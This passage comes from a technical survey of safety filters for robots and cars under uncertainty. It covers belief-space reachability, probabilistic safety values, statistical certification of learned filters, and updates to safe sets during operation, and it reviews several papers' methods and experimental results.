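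A planner that took the ordinary approach of replanning whenever its predictions changed failed every test against an adversary, Hu and colleagues report on their project page. Small deviations by the adversary quickly and sharply shifted the network's predictions, and the planner did not allow for such shifts. All the policies got through the junction when tested against a recorded driver who was not trying to cause a crash. These examples show that replanning can fail where anticipating the change succeeds, but not how often this would happen in traffic.

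The analysis also covered cases where the car's initial belief is badly wrong. In one 18-dimensional example, the car initially assigned 92% probability to the hypothesis that the person would not cross and 1% to each of the other goals, below the 5% threshold for goals. The person crossed, and at one point also violated the inference hypothesis. The learning-aware car recovered and reached its target. The car using the contingency policy and the car that considered only the most likely type both collided with the person, and the fully cautious car stopped until time ran out.

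### The probability of staying safe for ever

Li, Tang and Azizan (2026), in *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability*, weight each possibility by its probability instead of using a threshold to separate those the car must survive from those it ignores. Meta-reinforcement learning trains a policy on many related tasks so that it can adapt to a new one after little experience. The robot does not know which task it faces, and its belief is a probability distribution over tasks.

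Their safety value is the probability, given the current belief, that the robot will never break a constraint. Write s for the joint state, and let g(s) be 1 if the present state is safe and 0 if it is not. The value of taking action u and then acting as safely as possible is

Q(s, u) = g(s) × E[ V(s′) ],  V(s) = max over u of Q(s, u)

The expectation E averages over what the robot might observe next, and s′ includes the belief after that observation. Multiplying by g(s) makes the value zero once a failure has occurred, so later good behaviour cannot make up for the failure.

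Suppose the braking car is travelling at 20 m/s, 50 m from a stationary obstacle, and assigns a probability of 90% to a dry road and 10% to a wet one. If it brakes fully now, it stops in time on either road, so the value of braking is 1. If it coasts for 10 m first, it can still stop in time on a dry road but not on a wet one, so the value of coasting is 0.9 and braking is the safest action. If the gap is already 30 m, the best possible value is 0.9, because the car cannot stop in time on a wet road whatever it does.

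The equation alone does not determine the answer, since a value of zero everywhere also satisfies it. Li and colleagues therefore add a discount factor γ, much as Fisac and colleagues did for the worst-case equation:

Q(s, u) = g(s) × { (1 − γ) + γ × E[ V(s′) ] }

This has a single solution, which is the probability of avoiding failure if the episode may end after each step with probability 1 − γ. The result is again optimistic. With γ = 0.99, a state that inevitably leads to failure in 100 steps has a value of 0.63, although the true probability of staying safe forever is zero.

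An exact belief over tasks is usually too complicated to compute. The practical algorithm, Information Safety Dual Actor-Critic (ISDAC), instead uses a neural network to summarise the robot's experience so far as a short list of numbers with an uncertainty attached. One pair of networks learns to perform the task, and a second pair learns the safety value and a fallback policy. When the safety value of a proposed action falls below a cut-off just under 1, the fallback policy takes over. The weights stay fixed after training, so the robot adapts only through changes in the summary.

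Li and colleagues tested ISDAC on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. In one test, the robot had to run forwards or backwards without exceeding a speed of 6. In the other, it had to match an unknown target speed between 0 and 3 without exceeding 1.5, so some targets were above the limit. The second test used 100 tasks for training and 30 others for evaluation. ISDAC kept violations close to zero in both tests. PEARL, a standard meta-learning algorithm, often broke the limits. A version of PEARL with a constraint on expected cost broke them less often, but its violations stayed well above zero. Each result is an average over three training runs.

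These tests are good evidence that ISDAC can learn a limit and respect it while working out its task, but they do not show that the belief makes the robot safer. Within each test, the tasks differ only in the reward, while the speed limit and the robot's dynamics stay the same. A robot that did not know its task could therefore stay safe by keeping its speed below the limit. The theory concerns cases where safety itself depends on the unknown, such as road friction. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) tests a situation closer to this. Its filter infers hidden dynamics during operation, and it reduced violations in simulations outside the range of its training, although its theory limits only the average rate of violations.

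The probability in ISDAC also depends on the distribution of training tasks, which serves as the robot's initial belief. The evaluation tasks came from the same distribution. If one training road in a thousand is icy and the car then spends a winter in the mountains, its safety values will be too high until it has observed enough ice, and it may crash before then.

### When the robot is unsure of its own position

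A robot may be uncertain about its own position as well as about another agent or the task, and then it cannot directly check whether it is inside the safe set. *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova, 2026) addresses how such a robot can reach a goal while avoiding hazards. The robot represents its belief as thousands of candidate positions. It moves each candidate according to the dynamics model and favours those that fit new measurements.

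The method uses three layers instead of solving one equation for everything. A simple controller steers the average candidate towards the goal. A second controller, trained by reinforcement learning, adjusts this motion so that the candidates draw closer together. A safety filter then changes the resulting action as little as possible while keeping a chosen share of the candidates (99% in most of the simulations) out of the hazard. The filter can run much faster than the other layers, which matters because avoiding a wall requires quick reactions, while gathering information requires planning further ahead.

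In one simulation, the robot moves along a line and gets its best measurements at the edge of the hazard. The full system reached the goal safely in 99 of 100 runs. Without the information-gathering layer it succeeded in 51, and without the safety filter in 3, because the robot entered the hazard while trying to locate itself. Existing planners that search over future actions and observations succeeded in at most 56, but they were built to meet a different requirement, limiting expected cost. Vahs and colleagues also ran the system on a floating platform that imitates weightlessness and can locate itself only by bumping into walls. It reached its goal through a narrow corridor after one bump reduced its vertical uncertainty.

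The filter's guarantee weakens with every measurement. If each interval between measurements is safe with probability at least 1 − δ, then M intervals are safe with probability at least (1 − δ)^M. At 99% per interval and five measurements a second, the guarantee for ten seconds, or 50 intervals, is only about 60%. In a simulated version of the bumping task, the designers had to lower the probability to 90% per interval because otherwise the robot would not move, which reduced the ten-second guarantee to about 0.5%. The robot stayed safe in up to 97% of those runs, so the bound is very loose. To guarantee 99% over 50 intervals, the robot would need about 5,000 candidates and would have to keep every one safe.

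The guarantee also assumes that a measurement never turns an acceptably safe belief into an unsafe one. Vahs and colleagues did not observe such a change in their experiments, but a learning-aware analysis is meant to cover events of this kind. For example, a robot might bump into a wall and discover that it is much closer to the hazard than it would be under most of its candidates.

*Estimation-Aware Reachability* (Paudel and Borquez, 2026) includes such surprises in the analysis. Its joint state contains the robot's estimated position and the estimate's covariance, which describes the size and direction of the likely error. An imaginary adversary chooses every measurement within a range that grows with the uncertainty, and the analysis enlarges the failure set by a multiple of the likely error. The filter therefore uses a worst case for the measurements and a probability for the robot's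 true position.

In a simulated test of the estimation-aware filter, a car drove past an obstacle and away from a beacon that gave less accurate positions at greater distances. A filter that treated the estimate as exact allowed collisions in 61.3% of 2,000 runs, while the estimation-aware filter allowed none. A filter with a large fixed safety margin also prevented every collision, but it intervened in 49% of time steps, compared with 29% for the estimation-aware filter. An earlier kind of barrier filter, whose constraint did not allow for surprising measurements, allowed collisions in 1.2% of runs. In 78% of runs, measurement updates pushed its belief across the barrier it was meant to enforce.

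With the settings used for this car, Paudel and Borquez's guarantee is that the probability of being outside the failure set is at least 98.9% at any single moment. If the errors at 100 moments were independent, the probability of being safe at all of them could be as low as 33%. Real errors persist from one moment to the next, so the true figure should be higher, but the theory does not establish by how much. The filter can also be very cautious. In a pursuit test with deliberately noisy sensors, the set of positions it treated as unsafe was on average 37 times larger at the highest level of uncertainty than without estimation error, and the filter intervened in over 90% of runs.

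### Worst cases and probabilities

Whether the braking car at 20 m/s with 30 m to go counts as safe depends on the choice of method. The car assigns a 10% probability to a wet road, on which it can no longer stop. A threshold of 20% excludes the wet road from the analysis, so the car counts as safe, while a threshold of 5% includes it, so the car counts as unsafe. The probabilistic version gives a 0.9 probability of safety, which is more informative, but someone still has to decide whether that is high enough.

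*Solving Partially Observable Safety Games via Symbolic Memory Abstractions* (2026) uses a worst-case method without a threshold. The belief is the set of all states consistent with what the controller has done and observed, and the controller needs an action that is safe for every state in the set, now and up to a fixed horizon. It learns only by ruling states out. In the pedestrian case, a movement at −5 m/s rules out a pedestrian and a movement at +1 m/s rules out a Segway, but a person standing still remains a possible Segway rider for as long as they stand there. A car using this method could not dismiss the Segway too early. It would also gain nothing from learning while the person's behaviour was ambiguous, which is when the threshold method gains most.

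All of these methods depend on the list of hypotheses. Someone crossing on an electric scooter at 10 m/s in the positive direction fits neither type, and the policy that guards against both types is no better prepared for this than the others. In the five-dimensional trials, the surprising moves always belonged to one of the two types. The policy's perfect record there shows that it is robust to errors of inference, but the trials did not test it against kinds of people the designers had not considered.

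The threshold method can tolerate inaccurate probabilities. As long as the true type's probability stays above the threshold when it matters, the guarantee holds even against someone trying to cause a crash. If that probability falls below the threshold, the guarantee no longer holds, and the analysis doesn't indicate how bad the result will be. The rise from 5.7% to 36.4% in the 18-dimensional trials shows how sharply safety can decline.

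The probabilistic method uses all the information in the belief, so it depends on the probabilities being right. Accurate probabilities are more plausible for physical quantities with good records, such as road friction or the weight of a load, than for people. They are least plausible for a deceptive person, who may choose whichever behaviour the model assigns a low probability. An average can also hide a concentrated risk. If 1% of roads are icy and the filter accepts any policy with a safety probability of at least 99%, it can approve one that crashes on every icy road. Small failure probabilities also add up across a fleet. If each encounter is safe with probability 99.9%, a fleet with 10,000 encounters a day would have about ten failures a day.

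Hu suggests a compromise in which the robot uses the belief-space filter while its inference is reliable and switches to a cautious filter that doesn't use beliefs when it is not. This can work only if the robot is still inside the cautious filter's safe set when it switches. The belief-space filter saves time by letting the robot leave that set, for instance by passing close to someone who is almost certainly on foot. If the inference then appears unreliable, the cautious filter may have no safe action available. The robot therefore has to switch before it leaves the set, so it must predict at the start of an encounter whether its inference will remain reliable.

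## Statistical guarantees for learned filters, and how the filter disturbs them

A robot with 18 or 36 state variables has too many states to check them all, so engineers can instead start it from thousands of random states in a simulator and count how often its learned filter fails. From that count, they can calculate a statistical upper limit on the failure rate. The limit applies only to encounters like the simulated ones, and a filter changes the encounters it takes part in.

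### Certifying a filter by counting failures

Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, describe the basic test:

1. Take the states that the neural network classifies as safe, usually those with a learned safety value above some threshold δ.
2. Draw N of these states at random, each independently of the others.
3. Simulate the system from each state under the learned controller, and count the k runs that enter the failure set.
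4. Choose β, the acceptable probability that the certificate is wrong, and find the smallest ε for which

Σ (i = 0 to k) C(N, i) · εⁱ · (1 − ε)^(N−i) ≤ β

Here C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of N. The left-hand side is the probability of seeing k failures or fewer if the true failure rate were ε. When that probability is below β, any failure rate above ε would also produce so few failures with probability less than β. The engineer can then state, with confidence 1 − β, that at most a fraction ε of starting states lead to failure.

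If no run fails, only the first term remains, so (1 − ε)^N = β and ε = 1 − β^(1/N). For 1,000 runs and β = 0.05, this gives the 0.3% mentioned earlier. A single failure raises ε to 0.47%. With no failures but a stricter β of 10⁻⁵, ε is 1.1%. Certifying a failure rate of one in a million at β = 0.05 takes about three million runs without a failure. These numbers do not depend on how many state variables the system has, so the test still works when there are too many for a grid.

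Conformal prediction can also be used to derive the same inequality. It assumes exchangeability, which means the calibration runs and the new run could swap places without changing their joint distribution. If an engineer ranks N calibration runs and one new run by their worst safety margin, the new run is equally likely to take any of the N + 1 places. The probability that it falls among the k + 1 worst is (k + 1)/(N + 1), which limits the average failure rate. The binomial inequality gives a slightly higher figure because it also allows for an unlucky draw of calibration runs. Lin and Bansal prove that the usual form of conformal prediction is a special case of scenario optimisation, the older method from which they derived the test.

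Lin and Bansal's main example has three simulated cars that must avoid each other, with nine state variables in total. An earlier version of the test could certify only a set in which no sampled run failed. Allowing failures let them certify a set about 45% larger, while the certified safety level fell only from 99.999% to 99.974%. In the larger set, 731 of 3,684,118 runs failed. In a harder problem, landing a rocket between no-go zones, no part of the network's safe set reached a safety level of 99.99% until they retrained the network on the outcomes of simulated runs. A sizeable part then reached that level.

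In the three-car example, the controller steers all the cars and there are no disturbances. For a robot among people, someone also has to decide how the simulated people behave.

### Testing only where the belief is reliable

Hu applied the test to the learned belief-space filter in the 18-dimensional pedestrian-or-Segway encounter, using 20,000 runs of up to ten seconds each and β = 10⁻⁵. Each random start included a belief as well as positions and speeds. The simulated person followed a fixed policy trained to cause failures.

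In 475 of the 20,000 runs, inference failed, meaning that the person at some point made a move the car had ruled out. The car collided or left the road in 338 of these runs (71%), but in only 100 of the other 19,525 (0.5%). Most collisions and road departures therefore came from the car's mistaken belief about the person, not from errors in the neural network's safety values.

An engineer could respond by raising the threshold δ, but this shrinks the certified set everywhere, even where inference works well. Hu instead trained a classifier on a million simulated starts to predict from the starting state whether inference would remain reliable for the whole run. The trusted inference region consists of the starts that pass both the safety threshold and the classifier. Hu repeated the test with 20,000 new starts from this region.

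| | All starts in the learned safe set | Trusted inference region |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in 20,000 runs | 438 | 107 |
| Failures after inference failed | 338 | 101 |
| Failures after correct inference | 100 | 6 |
| Certified safety level | 97.34% | 99.21% |

Without the classifier, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.7 brought the certified level only to 98.7%. The filter would have to reject many more starts to match the trusted region's level this way.

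Failures that followed a correct inference fell from 100 to 6, which is surprising because the classifier was not trained to predict them. It probably rejected encounters that were hard for both the inference and the filter, such as those where a person was already close to the car. Nearly all the remaining failures still followed an inference error that the classifier had not predicted.

The certified percentage is higher because the classifier excludes risky starts, so the increase does not mean that the filter became safer. The car may still meet such situations on the road. On a separate set of 200,000 starts, the classifier rejected 4.67%. If it rejected the same share here, about 36% of the rejected starts would have ended in failure under the original filter.

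When Hu's procedure rejects a starting state, the system can either refuse to use the filter, which in assisted driving means handing control back to the driver, or switch to a more cautious filter certified for that state, if one exists. The 99.21% figure does not include either case. The overall failure rate would stay below 1% only if the driver or backup filter failed in no more than about 5% of the rejected encounters, which are the most difficult ones. A driver who has just taken over may have only seconds to understand the situation.

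### What the certified percentage leaves out

The guarantee is an average over starting states, so it can hide a concentrated risk, like the icy roads in the previous section. The average also depends on how the engineer samples those states. If real traffic produces dangerous starting states ten times as often as the simulator did, a certified failure rate of 0.79% could become nearly 8%.

The certificate also holds only for the opponent used in the test. Hu argues that testing against a strong adversary is still useful, because a less aggressive person will typically cause no more failures. This argument is reasonable for ordinary pedestrians but weaker for a different adversary, since the gameplay filter for walking robots lost nearly every simulated game against an adversary trained to exploit it.

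Hu also assumes that the actions of the car and the person do not change the distribution of their interactions. This assumption is standard in the field but awkward for a safety filter, whose purpose is to change how an encounter goes. The problem is limited inside the simulator because the calibration runs already include the filter and so reflect its effect on the simulated person. The count is therefore valid for that combination of filter, task policy and opponent. If real people react to the car differently from the simulated person, or if engineers change the filter after the test, the calibration runs no longer represent what will happen.

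Repeating the check during a long encounter, which Hu suggests as an option, raises a similar problem. The state after ten seconds results from the filter's own actions, which may lead the car to some parts of the trusted region far more often than random sampling did. The certified average may therefore not apply to the next ten seconds.

Retraining can have the same effect. In *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, Prashant and Easwaran (2026) compute a strict and a lenient certificate for a learned policy, then train it further on situations that pass only the lenient one, where safety is uncertain. But their guarantees assume that the runs sampled in training represent those in deployment, and each round of training produces a policy that needs new certificates.

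### How a certificate changes the data behind it

Suppose a car predicts a pedestrian's path and plans to stay outside a circle of radius r around each predicted position. Engineers want the circle to contain the pedestrian's whole path in 90% of encounters. Pedestrians move aside when a car comes close, which takes them off the predicted path. Suppose that the radius needed for 90% is 1.5 − 0.5r metres when the car uses a radius of r. The following can then happen:

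1. The engineers start cautiously with r = 2 m. They record encounters and find that a radius of 0.5 m would have been enough.
2. They certify 0.5 m and give it to the planner, so the car now passes much closer to people.
3. Pedestrians step further aside, and the radius needed for 90% grows to 1.25 m.
4. The certified circle of 0.5 m now contains far fewer than 90% of the paths.

The engineers' statistics were correct, but their data described pedestrians near a car that kept its distance, and the certificate led to the deployment of a car that behaved differently.

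If they keep recalibrating, the radius changes to 1.25 m, then 0.88 m, then 1.06 m, and eventually settles at 1 m, where the certificate matches how pedestrians behave at that radius. If pedestrians reacted twice as strongly, the radius needed would be 2 − r, and recalibration starting from 2 m would alternate between 0 and 2 m forever.

### Recalibrating until the radius settles

*Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) turns this repeated recalibration into a method. The robot runs with its current safety margins, engineers collect new interactions, and conformal prediction gives new margins. A smoothing step then moves the old margins only part of the way to the new ones. These steps repeat until the margins barely change.

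The convergence proof uses two sensitivities: how much the calibrated margins change when the interactions change, and how much the interactions change when the margins do. If their product is below 1, each round brings the interactions closer to a single stable distribution. The safety guarantee applies only at that distribution, not to the rounds before it.

Binny and Dixit tested the method on simulated vehicles whose paths crossed. In the two-vehicle test, one vehicle used conformal margins and the other simply avoided collisions. In the three-vehicle test, all three used conformal margins. The table gives percentages. "Outside margin" means a vehicle's actual position was further from its predicted position than the margin allowed. A run succeeded if the vehicle reached its goal within 30 seconds without a collision.

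| Method | Two vehicles: outside margin (target 15) | Collisions | Success | Three vehicles: outside margin (target 10) | Collisions | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | – | 43.0 | 57.0 | – | 35.2 | 24.5 |
| Calibrated once | 0.3 | 0.0 | 90.5 | 40.4 | 2.3 | 88.5 |
| Recalibrated repeatedly | 12.4 | 0.5 | 96.5 | 11.0 | 1.0 | 87.5 |
| Recalibrated, predictor retrained | 4.1 | 1.5 | 97.0 | 7.1 | 0.0 | 97.0 |

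Calibrating only once made the margins far too large with two vehicles, where some runs ended in deadlock, and far too small with three, where the error rate was four times the target. An engineer therefore cannot fix the problem just by assuming that the old certificate is slightly optimistic. In the two-vehicle test, 200 runs gave zero, one and three collisions for the three calibrated methods, and these counts are too close to rank the methods.

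The earlier rounds could be dangerous, so they should be run in a simulator. In the two-vehicle test without retraining, the collision rate was 42.5% before the first calibration, 0% after it and 6.5% after the second, when the margins had shrunk too far. In the three-vehicle test without retraining, the margins began to change again when Binny and Dixit continued past the stopping point. They conclude that the point where the margins had settled was unstable, so a small difference between two rounds is not good evidence that the process has converged.

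### Adding a margin for people's reactions

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, aim to keep every round safe. Before changing the policy, their method calculates how much people's behaviour could shift in response and enlarges the radius accordingly. If q is the radius calibrated under the present policy and r the radius now in use, the next radius r′ must satisfy

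r′ ≥ q + κ·|r′ − r|

The constant κ limits how much people's behaviour can shift for each metre of change in the radius. In the pedestrian example, κ = 0.5, r = 2 and q = 0.5, so the smallest radius that satisfies the rule is (0.5 + 0.5 × 2)/1.5 = 1 m. Pedestrians need exactly 1 m when the radius is 1 m, so this radius covers the first change of policy. Simple recalibration would have given 0.5 m.

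In each round, if the planner can find a plan for the new radius, the next policy is guaranteed, with confidence 1 − δ in the calibration data, to be safe with probability at least 1 − α. The engineers must start with a radius they already know to be safe, which can be very large.

In a simulated test with a car and a pedestrian, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues used α = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and 1,000 runs per round. The radius shrank and settled near 0.78 m, and coverage, the share of pedestrian paths inside the certified region, stayed at the 90% target. With simple recalibration, coverage fell to nearly zero in the early rounds, before the radius stabilised. A radius calibrated only once, about 0.54 m, also covered almost none of the paths. The certificate no longer applies to a path that leaves the region, though such a path does not always lead to a collision.

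A second test, with six quadrotors, gives less information about safety. The radius shrank from 8 m to about 1 m and the controlled quadrotor made better progress, but none of the four methods compared had any collisions. The other five quadrotors had also learned to avoid collisions, and their behaviour changed little when the policy changed.

Convergence requires a stricter condition than safety. The general convergence proof requires κ below 1/3, and the quadrotor test used 0.6, but the 1/3 limit comes from rounds in which the radius has to grow. While the radius only shrinks, as it did in the test from its large starting value, the same calculation gives convergence for any κ below 1, apart from sampling error.

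The harder problem is finding κ for real people. The paper's formula multiplies the planner's sensitivity by the largest possible reaction of the other agents, which accumulates over the length of the plan. For example, if a plan has 50 steps over five seconds, and a pedestrian's speed changes by at most 0.5 m/s for every metre of change in the car's position, then by the formula a 1 m/s change in the car's speed could move the pedestrian by up to 12.5 m. To keep κ below 1/3, an extra metre of radius could change the car's planned speed by no more than 0.027 m/s, so the planner could barely respond to a larger radius. Estimating the sensitivities from data gives more usable numbers, but the guarantee then depends on an estimate of how strongly people react.

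The certificates' error probabilities also add up across rounds. With δ = 0.05 in each of 20 rounds, the union bound on the probability that at least one certificate is wrong reaches 100%. Getting 95% confidence over all 20 rounds requires δ = 0.0025 in each, which is a small change in practice. With 1,000 runs per round, the calibrated radius must cover 95.5% of the recorded paths instead of 93.9%.

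### A switching threshold that moves during operation

Adaptive Conformal Filtering (ACoFi), from *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, does not rely on exchangeable data. It adjusts its switching threshold based on the errors it measures as it runs. This changes the policy's switching rule, but the network's weights stay fixed.

Before each step, a neural network predicts the safety value of the task policy's action. One step later, the new observation gives an updated estimate, and the filter records by how much the prediction was too high. It then adds a margin to the switching threshold, large enough to cover a share 1 − αₜ of the overestimates so far. After each step, it updates αₜ:

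αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − errₜ)

Here errₜ is 1 if the latest overestimate exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise, α is the target error rate, and λ sets how fast αₜ adapts. With α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, as in one of the experiments, an error lowers αₜ by 0.04 and a step without an error raises it by 0.01. A lower αₜ makes the margin larger, so the filter intervenes earlier. When αₜ is close to zero, the fallback policy takes over regardless of what the network predicts.

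If αₜ starts at 0.2, the theorem guarantees that the average error rate over T steps is at most 0.2 + 17/T. It needs no assumption about where the data come from, so it still holds when the filter changes them. But it limits only the average, so a run of 1,000 steps with 200 errors satisfies it whether the errors are spread evenly or occur consecutively.

The update rule limits such clusters only loosely. After 80 steps without an error, αₜ has risen from 0.2 to 1, and the margin has shrunk to almost nothing. It then takes 25 consecutive errors to bring αₜ back to zero and force a switch to the fallback, if each overestimate exceeds the margin at that step. At ten steps a second, this takes 2.5 seconds, as long as the braking car needs to stop from 20 m/s on a dry road. Like the MH-96, which raised its gain until it detected an oscillation, ACoFi relaxes its threshold until errors appear,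 so its margin against a sudden change is smallest after a long stretch without errors.

An error in this sense is an overestimate, which does not necessarily make the action dangerous, since the true value may still be well above zero. The paper calls its guarantee soft. It assumes only that the fallback policy is the safest one available, not that it is safe.

In the harder of the two experiments, a simulated car used camera images to drive to a series of goals among obstacles for 1,000 steps. On average, 287 steps were unsafe without a filter, 140 with a fixed threshold, 36 with ACoFi at α = 0.2 and 20 with ACoFi at α = 0.1. The car reached 5.9 goals without a filter and about 1.2 with either the fixed threshold or ACoFi at α = 0.2, so most of the loss in performance came from using any filter at all. However, the experiment counted a step as unsafe when the learned safety value was negative,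 and did not count collisions. This measure favours a filter that uses the same value to decide when to intervene, so the results are weaker evidence about crashes than a count of collisions would be.

### Planning so that a fallback remains available

Moving the threshold does not help if the fallback policy can no longer keep the system safe when it takes over. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) addresses this problem for robots that estimate their position with a camera and a neural network. In rain or at night, the network's estimate can suddenly become useless, and the robot must continue with its remaining sensors, which cannot determine its position.

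Their controller depends on a recovery set, which contains states where the robot can safely remain without the camera. For a drone, this might mean being landed away from a road, and for an aircraft on a runway, being stopped. At each step, the controller makes two plans that begin with the same action. One continues the task, and the other reaches the recovery set using only the reliable sensors. The second plan must work for every disturbance within a known bound and every normal error in the position estimate. If the network fails after the shared action, the robot can follow the rest of the second plan.

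In one simulation, a drone had to cross a road. It slowed down and kept a landing place on the near side within reach until it could be sure of reaching one on the far side. With a controller that looked for a landing place only after the camera failed, the drone had to land on the road. The simulated drone had a perfect monitor that detected every camera failure immediately.

A real monitor has to infer a failure from an anomaly score, such as how poorly a second neural network can reproduce the camera image. Sinha and colleagues calibrate the alarm on runs in which the robot's true position is known. They record the score at the first moment in each run when the position error exceeds its normal bound, and set the alarm so that it would have missed only about a share δ of these failures. The probability of missing the first failure in a new run is then at most

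δ + 1/(n + 1) + D

where n is the number of recorded failures, and D measures how much the situation at the first failure differs between calibration and deployment. With 50 recorded failures and δ = 0.05, the first two terms add up to 7%. Nobody can usually calculate D, and it includes any change in the data that the controller itself causes.

Sinha and colleagues remove D by collecting the data with the same controller they will deploy. During calibration, a supervisor that knows the robot's true position replaces the alarm and triggers the fallback as soon as the estimate fails. Up to the first failure, the robot therefore moves as it will in service. This avoids the circularity in the pedestrian example, where the engineers collected data with a more cautious car. D is zero only if the environment also stays the same, so a monitor calibrated in rain and snow has no guarantee in smoke.

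The complete system was tested on a simulated aircraft taxiing down a runway. The neural network had been trained on 40,000 images taken on clear mornings, and the test added rain, snow and darkness. After 100 calibration runs, the share of missed failures in 900 new runs stayed within the guaranteed limit at every setting. With a limit of 10%, the aircraft never left the runway. In over 80% of the runs in which the fallback stopped the aircraft, the aircraft would otherwise have left the runway. False alarms were close to zero even with a limit of 5%.

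This is stronger evidence than the learned safety score in the ACoFi experiment, because it counts the failure that matters. But the method cannot return to normal operation after an alarm, and the aircraft had an easy fallback because braking to a stop was always safe. A car that stops in its lane in motorway traffic may cause the collision that the fallback is meant to prevent. It would need a different recovery set, such as the hard shoulder, and would have to keep that set within reach at every step.

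## Updating the model and the safe set during operation

In the tests by Sinha and colleagues, the drone and the aircraft lost a camera, but their dynamics models stayed correct. Often, though, the dynamics or the surroundings change, as when a drone picks up a parcel, a car drives from asphalt onto ice, or a block falls across a corridor that the map shows as clear. A robot that updates its dynamics model or map must also update its safe set, because the safe set depends on what the controller can still do and what it has to avoid.

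### Updates that enlarge the safe set and updates that shrink it

*Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly* (Tonkens, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) sorts changes to the robot or its environment by whether they enlarge or shrink the true safe set. Stronger actuators, smaller disturbances and fewer obstacles enlarge it, while weaker actuators, larger disturbances and new obstacles shrink it. After an enlarging change, the robot is still inside the safe set, so learning of the change late only loses time. After a shrinking change, the robot may be in a state that was safe under the old model but is unsafe under the new one. For example, if the road turns wet when the braking car is travelling at 20 m/s with a gap of 30 m, its safety value drops from 5 m to −20 m.

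Faster detection solves only part of this problem. Suppose the road turns wet while the car is coasting at 20 m/s, and the filter takes τ seconds to detect it. The car can still stop if the gap was at least 50 + 20τ metres when the road changed, which is 70 m for τ = 1 and 52 m for τ = 0.1. But a filter using a dry-road model lets the gap shrink to 25 m. If the road turns wet when the gap is between 25 and 50 m, the car cannot stop in time even with instant detection.

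New data can enlarge or shrink the safe set even when the machine has not changed. If the analysis starts with a cautious bound on the disturbances, data can narrow the bound and enlarge the safe set. *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) instead fits a set of disturbances that explains the trajectories recorded so far. New extremes in the data enlarge that set, which can shrink the safe set. Engineers set a parameter λ according to how much they still trust the old data. With λ = 1, the updated model must cover both old and new trajectories. If the machine has changed, the engineers can lower λ so that the model must cover every new trajectory but not every old one. They then repeat the reachability analysis to check that enough margin remains.

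### Learning a bound on disturbances

*Learning Safety Filters for Unknown Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (Farokhi, Leong and colleagues, 2021) studies a simple case in which learning enlarges the set of permitted actions. The system obeys x′ = Ax + Bu + w, where w is random noise. The matrices A and B never change, but the designer knows only an upper bound on their size. At each step, the filter fits A and B to all the data so far and predicts the next state. It accepts a control input only if the predicted state is inside the safety limits by a margin.

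One part of the margin covers errors in the fitted model. It shrinks to zero as data accumulate, provided the system keeps moving in enough different ways, a condition known in adaptive control as persistent excitation. The other part covers noise and is proportional to 1/√δ, where δ is the accepted probability of breaking a limit at the next step. Cutting δ from 1% to 0.01% therefore makes this part ten times as wide.

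The proof holds at every step with whatever data have arrived, so it covers the learning rule. But it assumes an acceptable input exists. The risk also adds up over a run, because δ applies to each step separately. If A or B changes during operation, the old data bias the fit and the theorem no longer applies.

In *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017) handle machines with nonlinear dynamics. They estimate the disturbance at each state with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates an unknown function from noisy measurements and gives the uncertainty of the estimate at every point. From this estimate they compute a range of disturbances that contains the true one at any single state with probability p, then solve the Isaacs equation again with that range. Where the robot has collected good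 data, the range is narrow and the safe set can grow.

This guarantee, like Paudel and Borquez's, is weaker over a whole trajectory than at a single moment. However, a disturbance outside the range is not always harmful, since it may push the robot away from danger.

The framework also checks during operation whether the model can still be trusted. The fallback policy takes over when the robot reaches the boundary of the safe set or when new measurements reduce confidence in the learned range. In the experiment, a quadrotor learned to fly by reinforcement learning without crashing, and retreated from a strong disturbance that the researchers introduced in flight.

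Retreating early works because a positive safety value is a reserve. If the car always keeps V at 10 m or more, it has at least 35 m to stop from 20 m/s, so it can still stop if the available braking falls from 8 to 5.7 m/s². The car depends on this reserve until measurements reveal the change, and the check cannot help after a larger drop.

Recomputing the safe set also takes time. In *A Framework for Online Updates to Safe Sets for Uncertain Dynamics*, Shih, Meier and Rai cite a reachability computation that took three days for a system with four state variables. They also object that the reachability framework assumes disturbances that do not depend on the control input. A robot arm that picks up a heavy object violates this assumption, because the same motor force then moves the arm less.

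### Computing safe sets in advance for many models

A robot can avoid recomputing its safe set during operation if engineers compute safe sets for many possible models before it enters service. Borquez, Nakamura and Bansal (2022), in *Parameter-Conditioned Reachable Sets for Updating Safety Assurances Online*, make the safety value a function of the state and of parameters that describe the machine and its surroundings. When the parameters change, the robot looks up the safety value for the new parameters. Borquez, Nakamura and Bansal tested the method in simulation.

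For the braking car, the parameter is the available braking deceleration a, and the family of safety values is V(x; a) = gap − v²/(2a). At 20 m/s with a gap of 40 m, the value is 15 m for a = 8 m/s², zero for a = 5 m/s² and −10 m for a = 4 m/s². If the estimate of a falls, the filter can respond at the next control step.

Shih and colleagues adapt this idea to systems that are too large for a grid. They train a fallback policy by reinforcement learning, using the discounted safety equation, and give it the dynamics parameters as an extra input. During operation, the robot keeps a range of plausible values for these parameters and simulates the fallback policy from its present state under several of them. If the resulting safety value is above a threshold ε, the robot may take any action. Otherwise it follows the fallback policy for its best estimate of the parameters. In simulation, a quadrotor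 (eight state variables) and a three-link arm (six) reliably avoided obstacles.

This filter checks the current state, not the proposed action, so ε has to be large enough to cover the worst action the task policy could take in one step. The parameter range also has to contain the true values. Shih and colleagues start with a cautious safe set and update it as data arrive. This approach suits a fixed but unknown mass better than one that changes suddenly.

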